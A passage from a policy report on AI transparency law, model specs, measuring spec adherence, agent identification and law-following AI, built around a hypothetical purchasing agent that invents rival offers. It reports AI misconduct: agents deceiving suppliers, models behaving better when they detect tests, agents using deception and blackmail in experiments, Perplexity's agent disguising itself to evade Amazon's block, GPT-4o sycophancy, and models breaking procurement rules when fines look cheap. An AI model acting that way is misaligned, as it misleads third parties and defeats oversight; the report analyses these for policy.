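The AI Office can request technical documentation on a model's design, training process, training data, computing power and energy use. A developer whose model reaches the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

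Developers must give builders who put the model into their own products enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, including, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. This duty is broader than the one for high-risk uses because it covers low-risk uses, such as buying saucepans, as well as high-risk ones, such as hiring staff. Developers of models with open licences and public weights don't have to give documentation to builders or the AI Office, unless the models pose systemic risk.

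A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details the Act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks developers of systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They need to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The kind of document that California requires companies to post on their websites can therefore stay between the company and the regulator in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

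The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is four months old, and outsiders will find its early stages hard to follow because the AI Office can ask a company for documents without announcing it.

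In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act. They would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and would not change the start dates for general-purpose models. One amendment would directly affect agents by having the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would cover ChatGPT Agent, but not an agent that HubSpot runs on OpenAI's models.

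### China and South Korea

China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 interim measures, also require companies to give information mostly to the state. A company whose public service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. It must also explain the source, scale and type of its training data to them on request. The public can see that a service has registered, but not the assessment. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labelling and imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models, who report to a ministry.

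The table sets the main laws side by side.

| Law | Who owes the duty | What the public sees | What only the state sees | Maximum penalty | Mentions agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more if revenue exceeds $500m | Framework; transparency report with risk summaries | Incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | $1m per violation, large developers only | No |
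| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Same | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | $1m, then $3m per later violation, large developers only | No |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (in stages, 2027–28) | Same | Same documents as California, plus a redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use | $1m, then $3m per later violation | No |
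| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025; fines from August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models; more above 10^25 operations | Training-data summary | Technical documents; safety reports; serious incidents | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No |
| China's interim measures (August 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Registration | Security assessment; algorithm filing; training data on request | Warnings, orders and suspension; fines under other laws | No |

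A law can still cover an agent where the last column is marked "No". SB 53, for instance, defines an AI model as something that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can influence physical or virtual environments. A frontier model therefore remains covered when it runs an agent. The American laws leave out the scaffold and the company that wrote it.

### What the shop's agent would trigger

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer, the builder is a firm of thirty people, and the shop is in Lyon.

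The **model developer** would have nearly all the disclosure duties. Under the American laws, it would publish a framework and a transparency report, and the report would list the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. This list might help the builder, for example if the developer advises against unsupervised payments. Under EU law, the developer would publish the training summary and give the builder its technical documentation.

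The **builder** would owe nothing under the three state laws as long as it only writes a scaffold, because a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model. Its position is less clear if it fine-tunes the model, because SB 53 adds the computing power of fine-tuning to that of the original training but does not specify whether a second company that does the fine-tuning has "trained" a frontier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power, far more than a small builder will use. The builder would still have to design the agent so that people who deal with it directly know that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.

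The shop would not have to publish anything under these rules. WilmerHale noted that SB 53's requirements apply explicitly to large developers "as opposed to deployers", and most of the EU's duties on deployers apply only to high-risk uses.

The supplier who cut its price could therefore learn that a machine wrote the emails and read the model developer's plans for preventing a biological attack, but could not find out how often the agent invents rival offers. The state bans on false statements would not help, because they cover only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. If the builder had advertised that its agent never deceives anyone, the supplier would have to rely on ordinary law against misleading business practices.

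### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute imposes comparable duties, and the bills under discussion work in quite different ways.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), which is not law, relies on disclosure. A 2023 bill of the same name would have had the Federal Trade Commission write standards for what developers must tell the public about training data, a model's limits and how it was tested. Under this approach, Congress chooses the subjects and an agency settles the details, so the required disclosures could change without a new statute.

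Three later proposals would do much more than require developers to publish information. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards.
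- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to the supplier's problem, because it concerns harm to someone who never chose to use the model. It would also give developers a financial reason to find out how their models treat such people. But none of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

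Another discussion draft, the bipartisan "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license independent organisations to audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### How much should the law demand?

Companies and advocates largely accept that some disclosure should be compulsory. They disagree about how much, from whom, and whether publication is enough.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, favours a short list of disclosures, such as who built a model, when it was released, what it is for and which languages it handles. A start-up could comply in an afternoon, and most of the facts are easy to check. SB 53 already requires almost exactly this of frontier developers that are not large. But nearly every company publishes these facts anyway. Wan and colleagues found the worst gaps in information about risk and training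 data, which the list would do little to fill.

Anthropic would ask for more, but from fewer companies. In July 2025 it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and banning false statements about compliance. It suggested exempting companies below a threshold such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment. The rules would apply to Anthropic, but it already published both documents, so the extra work would fall mainly on competitors that did not. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risk if only very expensive models can cause a catastrophe. It makes less sense for agents, because the size of a builder has little to do with how much its agent can spend. A small builder can give an ordinary model access to a bank account.

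Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no standard a company must meet. A large developer must describe its thresholds for danger but may set them wherever it likes. The objection has force, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. Because the law binds a company to its own framework, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Over time this could make frameworks less informative, though a company that weakens its framework must publish its reasons, which critics can then quote.

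The main defence of SB 53's approach is that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A fixed safety test written in 2024 might well be useless by now. That is a reason not to write tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to let an agency set them, since an agency can revise them. A New York bill, as summarised in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, and it was referred to committee the same day, the latest action recorded.

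## What should be published about how an agent behaves?

A developer can publish three kinds of information about an agent's behaviour: how it wants the agent to behave, how the agent behaved when measured, and what happened when the agent failed. Current law requires very little of this unless there is a risk of catastrophe. The supplier who cut its price because the shop's purchasing agent invented a rival offer would have wanted to know whether anyone had told the agent not to lie, how often it lied, and whether other suppliers had already complained.

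### Intended behaviour

Model specs are the main source on how developers intend their models to behave. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from ever producing sexual content involving minors, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid drastic or irreversible actions. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives two reasons to publish these documents. People can use them to decide whether a model suits them. Parents, for instance, can check how a developer wants its model to treat children. Users who know the rules can also report a model that breaks them.

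Few companies publish a spec. In 2025, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argued for compulsory specs in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that only OpenAI made its spec public at the time. Chan later counted two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the three model families behind most widely used agents. Google DeepMind once published rules for a research model called Sparrow, but Chan thinks it is unclear whether they apply to the company's current models.

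In the shop's case, the builder's intentions matter at least as much. A model developer serves every kind of customer and is unlikely to write rules for the kitchenware trade. Chan suggests that "downstream specs", written by the companies that build on a model or deploy it, could be more useful than the developer's own. The purchasing agent's builder might need only a page, in which it could promise that the agent never mentions a rival offer unless it has that offer in writing, and that the agent asks the shop before spending more than €2,000. A supplier could hold the builder to both promises.

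The system prompt usually contains operational details, such as a list of tools, that have little to do with how the developer wants the model to behave. Developers write specs mainly for human readers, and the model may never see the spec while it works. A published prompt is therefore better evidence than a spec of what the builder told the agent, provided it is the prompt in use. Chan describes a way to check this, called hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a signed record that outsiders can compare with the published text. Attestation may slow the system down.

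Even a complete and genuine set of instructions is only evidence of how the agent is meant to behave. The agent may not follow them, and a developer that had trained a model to secretly favour the developer's interests would be unlikely to say so in a spec.

### Chan's proposal for measuring adherence

Chan wants developers to publish evidence that their models follow their specs. Without it, he argues, people may trust a model that ignores its spec, and a developer can respond to public criticism by rewriting the document and leaving the model alone. His proposal has four parts:

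- **A result for each stated behaviour.** The system card would report a test of every behaviour in the spec or explain why there was none. Broad rules would have several results. OpenAI's rule on honesty, for instance, includes separate instructions not to lie and to express uncertainty.
- **Results after release.** The developer would keep measuring the model in real use, preferably in a way that protects users' privacy, and publish what it found in regular reports, updated system cards or a live dashboard.
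- **A compiled list of violations.** Each entry would describe a significant incident and its severity, the investigation, the remedy, and any change meant to prevent a repeat. Each rule in the spec could link to the incidents in which a model broke it.
- **A description of the process.** This could include who is responsible for adherence, how often the company tests it, which results would make the company withdraw a model, and whether employees may blow the whistle on serious violations.

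The first part would expose a gap in testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers sandboxes and the avoidance of "data-destructive actions". OpenAI's spec makes a broader promise that the model will stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and pause for approval when it should, but Chan found no clear test of it. That promise may be the most important one in the spec for a customer about to give an agent access to a company bank account.

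Tests before release also miss some failures. Safeguards can weaken over very long sessions, which short tests do not reproduce, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Results from real use would help with both problems, but the model developer would need the builder's or the customer's records to produce such results for an agent.

Chan acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposal. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company had followed its stated process or scored itself honestly. The most informative details, such as how a company creates its training data, may be too commercially valuable to publish, and a list of what a company monitors could help attackers avoid detection. Two companies may test the same behaviour in ways too different to compare. A low score may mean only that the behaviour is hard to instil.

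A more serious problem is that companies would have a reason to keep the promises in their specs vague, or to drop those they expect to break, as with California's safety frameworks. Chan replies that developers might still work on a difficult behaviour internally and announce it once they had succeeded. That may be true of a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but a small builder could delete the line about rival offers. A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing a few behaviours that every agent developer must report on, whether or not they appear in its spec. Chan leaves open whether the law should require any of this.

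### What "98% adherence" would mean

Suppose the builder publishes only that its purchasing agents follow their spec 98% of the time. Across all its customers, the agents take 5,000 actions a day, such as looking up a price, writing to a supplier or placing an order. The 98% figure could mean very different numbers of violations, depending on how the builder arrived at it.

| How the builder arrived at 98% | Violations a day, at 5,000 actions |
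|---|---|
| It checked every action correctly | 100 |
| It scored whole tasks of 20 actions, and 98% had no violation | 5 to 100 |
| It ran 500 representative tests and found 10 failures | Roughly 55 to 180 |
| It ran 50 representative tests and found 1 failure | Roughly 20 to 525 |
| It checked every action with a grader that misses half of all violations | 200 |

The ranges for the 50 and 500 tests are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for luck in the choice of test cases. They are reliable only if the tests resemble real work. If the builder tested only polite suppliers who quoted a fair price at once, the true figure could be well outside either range.

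Whether a compliance rate is measured per action or per task matters because errors accumulate over a task. If an agent follows the rules in 98% of its actions, and its errors are independent of each other, it would complete only about 67% of 20-action tasks without a violation (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An agent that completes 98% of such tasks without a violation would break a rule in only about one of every thousand actions.

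An average can also hide where the violations occur. Most of the 5,000 actions are look-ups, which give the agent no opportunity to deceive anyone. If only 250 are messages to suppliers, and all 100 violations are false statements in those messages, the agent lies in 40% of them, yet the builder could accurately report 98% compliance.

Disclosures should treat the severity of failures separately from their frequency, because a hundred failures to mention that a delivery date is uncertain would do less harm than one unauthorised order for €50,000. Rare and serious failures are also the hardest to measure. If an agent places an unauthorised order once in every 5,000 actions, a test of 500 actions has about a 90% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 5,000, the builder would need about 15,000 relevant tests without a failure.

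The reported figure also depends on the grader. Nobody can read 5,000 actions a day, so the builder would probably use another AI model to grade them. Chan notes that work on automated grading is at an early stage. If the grader misses half of all violations, a true figure of 96% is reported as 98%. If it catches every violation but also flags 1% of acceptable actions, a true figure of 99% is reported as 98% too. To make the figure useful, the builder would have to publish the number and type of test cases, what it counted as one case, separate results for serious violations, and how often the grader agreed with human reviewers.

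### What incident reports add

Unlike a percentage, an incident report can explain why a failure happened, but somebody must first notice the failure. Someone manipulated by a model may never realise it, and the supplier had no reason to suspect that the cheaper pans did not exist. A short list of incidents may therefore mean that the agent is reliable or that the developer doesn't look very hard for failures. Two well-known failures from 2025 show what different disclosure duties would have revealed, and when.

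On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed account on 2 May. The company explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it.

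A duty to publish the spec would have added nothing, since OpenAI had already published it. A duty to report a test result for each behaviour would have shown on the day of release that OpenAI had none for sycophancy, a week before the company's explanation. OpenAI might well have tested for it before release instead. The duty would have to cover updates as well as new models, because OpenAI made the change under an existing model name.

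In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted frequent antisemitic comments on the social network X. Chan attributes them to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In an apology four days later, xAI blamed a code update that unexpectedly restored old instructions for about 16 hours and led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. The two accounts differ on whether anyone broke company rules, but in both the instructions changed and the underlying model did not, so testing the model before release would have helped little.

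Publishing the prompt would not have been enough either. xAI had begun posting Grok's prompts online two months earlier, but a company that updates a page by hand cannot disclose a change it has overlooked. With signed attestation, anyone watching could have spotted within hours that the published prompt didn't match the one in use. A duty to describe the process for changing prompts might have helped sooner, because readers could have asked before July who could change Grok's instructions and who checked the changes. Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August, six weeks after the posts, still described no measures against unauthorised changes to the prompt.

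Both companies explained themselves within about a week, though no law required it. They had little choice, because many people had seen the failures and shared screenshots. An agent that misleads one supplier by email does not attract that kind of attention. The police who received Claude's false murder tip were unaware of it for more than two months. Compulsory incident reports would therefore matter more for agents than for public chatbots, and would depend more on the developer's own monitoring.

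### Identification at the moment of action

A spec or an incident list is of little use to someone who doesn't know that they are dealing with an agent, or whose agent it is. The agent can disclose this itself when it acts. On the web, the simplest way is to put its name in the short line of text that every browser sends to identify its software. But this line is easy to fake, so an agent can pose as Chrome, and a malicious program can use the name of a well-known agent.

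Signed requests are harder to fake. The developer holds a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The agent attaches a signature made with the secret key to each request, and the website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way. Signing is awkward when an agent runs on a user's own computer, because the developer must either store a key there, where someone could copy it, or sign each request remotely. A valid signature also shows only whose agent is calling, not what the user has authorised or whether the agent behaves well.

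Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting since 2025 over whether Perplexity's AI agent must identify itself. The agent, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, can shop on Amazon for a user who has logged in. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent in October 2025, accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon asked Perplexity in August to identify the assistant, Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon argued that it needs to know which visitors are agents to manage security risks, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet.

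Perplexity replied that customers were entitled to send their own assistant. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity wrote that Amazon should love easier shopping but cared more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results. Amazon also had its own shopping tools to promote, and it had already shown that agents that identify themselves can be restricted. In August 2025, PPC Land reported, Amazon changed the file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

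Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Courts put it on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect, according to a legal alert by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user gains access, with the assistant's help. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions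 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They limited the ruling to the hacking statutes and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of that report, no court had decided the case as a whole. The same weekend, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, which Amazon says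 also does not identify itself.

The appeals court did not decide whether an agent must give its name to a website. For now that depends largely on each site's terms, which the site can write to suit itself. A statute could require agents to identify themselves and set separate rules for when a site may turn them away. If the law requires only identification, a dominant shop can use the names to exclude its competitors' agents, and builders will have good reason to resist the requirement. Identification would still improve the other disclosures. A supplier that knows which agent sent a false quotation can report it to the right company, and a website can compare how different agents behave.

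### Two proposals for published specs

Two American proposals would offer developers something in return for publishing specs. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would offer protection from lawsuits. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft bill, would require some developers to publish specs and would restrict new state laws on AI for three years.

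| | RISE Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Any developer that wants the protection, including a company that sells an AI product under its own name | Developers of language models made mainly for children, or with 25 million monthly US users and foreseeable use by minors |
| Intended behaviour | Spec, system prompt, any guiding constitution, and instructions to the people who rate the model's answers | Principles, unbreakable rules, default behaviour, which instructions take priority, and how the spec guides training |
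| Measured behaviour | Model card with test methods and performance; known failure modes | Test evidence relevant to minors |
| Updates | Within 30 days of a new version or the discovery of a material failure mode | At least yearly and before material changes, with an archive of old versions and reasons for changes |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets unrelated to safety, each with a written justification | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, with a justification; the developer keeps the full text for five years |
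| Enforcement | The developer can lose its protection | The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties |

The RISE Act would reveal more about each product, including both the instructions it receives and the principles behind them. Its definition of "developer" is broad enough to include the builder of the purchasing agent. But the Act's protection covers only errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product for a client, and it excludes recklessness and wilful misconduct. A shopkeeper who buys saucepans is not a licensed professional, so the builder would gain nothing by publishing.

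Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose team advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it, according to VentureBeat (2025). His reservations were that a company can accept the risk of lawsuits and keep its spec secret, that thirty days is a long time in a crisis, and that companies may redact too much in the name of intellectual property. The Grok episode supports the concern about delay, since the faulty instructions were gone in less than a day. In addition, a developer that updates late would lose its protection only if the delay caused the harm.

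Ball's draft avoids the opt-out, at least for products with a very large audience. He argues that the law should make developers state publicly how their models will treat, for example, a child who talks about self-harm, but should not tell them what values to build in. Developers would also have to publish the order in which their models prioritise instructions. Because that order must cover the output of tools as well as instructions from developers and users, it would help readers judge an agent's exposure to prompt injection. But the draft would not apply to the purchasing agent's builder, which has too few users and does not train or fine-tune a model.

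Neither proposal would require developers to publish a result for each behaviour in the spec. Under the RISE Act, a developer would publish some kind of performance figures, and under Ball's draft, the largest developers would also publish a framework for testing catastrophic risks. The supplier would still not learn how often the agent invents offers. Ball's draft might also prevent a state from requiring those results itself, because it would bar states from imposing new "disclosure mandates" on developers for three years.

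The tracker in AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the RISE Act and no action since its introduction. Government purchasing may have more influence in the meantime. Chan notes that a federal executive order requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and open about ideological judgments, and that agencies can ask suppliers what they have done to make answers accurate. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must send their specs to the AI Office, but they need to document adherence only where a behaviour is relevant to a systemic risk, which a purchasing agent's honesty about the price of pans probably is not.

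## How could a developer disclose which laws its agent is built to obey?

A legal-design disclosure would be narrower than a model spec because it would cover only the laws a company designed its agent to obey. Kolt and colleagues report that the public has no detailed information about what role, if any, law plays in the design of widely used AI systems. OpenAI tells its models to comply with "applicable laws", but the supplier that cut its price for the shop in Lyon would learn little from that phrase.

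### Why build an agent to obey the law?

Conscience or fear of prison may lead an employee to refuse an order to commit fraud. An AI agent can't go to prison, and whether it refuses depends on how its developer trained it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal acts even when the people they work for want them. It contrasts these "law-following" agents with "AI henchmen", which are equally loyal but treat the law as just another risk to weigh. A henchman would avoid crimes that are easy to trace, because its owner could be taken to court for them, and commit others when it expected to get away with them. It would try something like the invented offer for pans, since the lie saves the shop money and the supplier will probably never find out.

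Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents could instead follow the law in general, because current models can already read statutes and judgments and look up changes in the law. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that law also has advantages over a company's own ethical principles. Elected legislatures make it, it comes from a small set of recognised sources, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

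O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law (tort law covers civil wrongs such as negligence) rather than asking for perfect obedience to every law, and would perhaps let an agent take some legal risks. They think the case is strongest for government agents, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They are unsure when to require law-following elsewhere, so a shop's purchasing agent is not central to their argument. At the 2025 workshop, some participants thought the threat of lawsuits would be enough to keep private companies within the law. Others doubted it, partly because insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have improved companies' security. A disclosure duty suits these uncertain cases because it requires less of a developer than a duty to make the agent follow the law.

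Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal sound and the technical half weak. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on agents themselves without giving them the rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish law already treats investment funds and communities of property owners in roughly this way. They have tax numbers and assets, and a regulator or court can fine them in their own name, although they are not legal persons. British authorised unit trusts are similar. (A disclosure duty doesn't need any of this, because it would fall on the company.)

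Hernandez Delgado argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no reason to think developers can instil obedience to law more easily than any other value. A model may obey the law only during tests, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Hernandez Delgado cites Anthropic experiments in which capable agents used deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. If this is right, a developer can easily list the laws its agent should obey, but will find it much harder to show that the agent obeys them.

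### Five design decisions

Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the model spec and system prompt in use, redacted where necessary to protect intellectual property. They also want to see the legal data used in development, such as statutes, judgments and examples labelled by experts. This data matters partly because laws change. If a legislature bans a non-stick coating after a model's training ends, the agent may keep buying pans with that coating unless it looks up the new rule. Finally, they want to see how the developer made each of the five legal design decisions.

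**Jurisdiction.** An agent could follow the law where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its deployer or the affected person is. For the shop, this could mean French law, Ohio law and, if the servers are in Dublin, Irish law. Courts have rules for such conflicts, and a contract can name its governing law, but a supplier reading the agent's first email has no contract yet. The agent may have to work out the jurisdiction from location data and customer records. Kolt and colleagues want developers to test whether agents do this correctly.

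**Areas of law.** Routine business raises many kinds of legal question. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose agents collect data from websites, search patents and write forecasts for investors. The work could breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead an investor. For a purchasing agent, the law of agency is especially relevant. It governs people who act for someone else, known as the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, show that computer scientists have neglected two of its concerns:

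- **Loyalty.** An agent might find an item at $425 but buy it at $450 because its maker has a deal with the dearer seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty to the principal.
- **Disclosure to third parties.** A seller needs to know that there is a principal behind the agent in order to decide whether to do business with them.

**Interpretive method.** Suppose the agent truthfully writes that "some pans like these sell for a fifth less", knowing that those pans are much thinner. A textualist, who goes by the wording of a rule, might allow this under a ban on false statements. A purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, would probably not. Hernandez Delgado sees a dilemma here, because an agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs the same moral and social judgment that makes it hard to give an AI system good values.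 A developer can't resolve this dilemma in a disclosure, but it can state which approach it chose and what the agent does when in doubt.

**Assurance level.** Depending on the rule, a builder can offer a formal guarantee that the agent cannot break it or only a probability that the agent will obey it. Ordinary software can block every payment that exceeds the shop's monthly limit. No comparable check exists for misleading a supplier, because whether a message misleads depends on its meaning and context. For that rule, the builder can offer only a measured failure rate.

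A developer could disclose how it enforces the agent's legal constraints. Technical means include training, instructions in the system prompt, filters on outgoing messages and limits on the agent's tools. Legal sanctions are the alternative, but they require someone to pay. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent who spends $150 on an errand with a $100 limit may have to cover the extra $50. A software agent has no money of its own, so the developer would have to disclose who pays for its mistakes.

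### A model disclosure for the purchasing agent

Suppose the agent buys for the shop in Lyon from suppliers in Europe and the United States. Its builder might publish a disclosure like the one below. The figures are invented, and a real builder would need a lawyer to choose the laws.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 3.2, running on one named, dated version of the model. We will revise this page before we change the model, the system prompt or the list of laws. |
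| Jurisdiction | French and EU law for everything the agent does. For messages to a supplier, also the law of the supplier's country. If the two differ, the agent follows the stricter one. If it can't satisfy both, it stops and asks the shop. |
| Areas of law | Fraud and misleading statements; limits on the agent's authority; sanctions; customs; safety of goods that touch food. **Not covered:** tax, data protection, and working conditions at suppliers. |
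| Interpretive method | Purpose over wording. A true statement counts as a violation if it would mislead an ordinary supplier. In doubt, the agent does not send the message. |
| Assurance level | *Spending limit:* software checks every payment, and the agent cannot switch the check off. *Sanctions:* software checks every supplier's name against the official list but may miss an alias. *False statements:* no guarantee. The agent made false statements in 6 of 1,500 simulated negotiations (0.4%; 95% confidence interval 0.15% to 0.87%). Five of the six occurred among the 300 negotiations with an urgent deadline. |
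| Enforcement mechanism | Instructions in the system prompt; a second model that reads outgoing messages; the software checks above. We compensate suppliers for losses from false statements. Complaints go to a named person. |
| Legal data | The agent consults a legal database that we update monthly. The model developer has not told us which legal texts it used in training. |

The builder could write most of this alone, but would need the model developer to provide the information for the last row and the shop to provide its location and contracts.

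The assurance entry would be the most useful to a supplier. The failure rate averages 0.4%, but it is 1.7% when the shop is in a hurry and less than 0.1% otherwise. A supplier that receives an urgent request could reasonably ask to see the rival quotation. The shop would learn that it has to watch for tax and data protection problems itself.

### "Complies with applicable law"

The builder could instead publish only the sentence "Our agent complies with applicable law." It could publish this about the agent in the table or about one it had never tested. Readers would not learn whether Ohio law counts, whether the agent may make misleading but true statements, or what it does when two laws conflict. The sentence would also be false for an agent that lied in six negotiations, while the builder could honestly sign the longer document about that same agent.

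Even the word "applicable" is unclear. Laws against fraud bind people and companies, and an AI agent is neither, so the sentence, read literally, might not require anything of the agent. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking which rules would apply if a human had done what the agent did.

OpenAI's Model Spec shows how much the wording matters. The first version said the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blogger thezvi criticised this in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* for going further than US law does. The February 2025 version was narrower, as thezvi reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the heading "Comply with applicable laws", it said the model "must not engage in illegal activity", including by producing illegal content or directly taking illegal actions. This was a platform rule, the highest rank in the spec, so neither the builder nor the shop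 could override it.

The rule serves OpenAI as well as the public. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to empower users, prevent serious harm and "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". That last aim gives the company good reason to prevent crimes that would embarrass it, but less reason to worry about a small lie to a supplier.

Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised constitution of 2026 no longer uses such texts, although Kolt and colleagues still count it among the documents that incorporate legal principles. The revised version also gives more guidance than the original on what Claude should do when its values conflict.

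### Do agents follow the rules they are given?

In the most relevant experiment, from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a company's procurement assistant and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt asked the assistant to be cost-conscious and described an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Two of the five suppliers held the relevant environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered in two. The researchers ran each request 25 times and varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it and the pressure on the assistant.

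When the prompt stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always recommended a certified supplier. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

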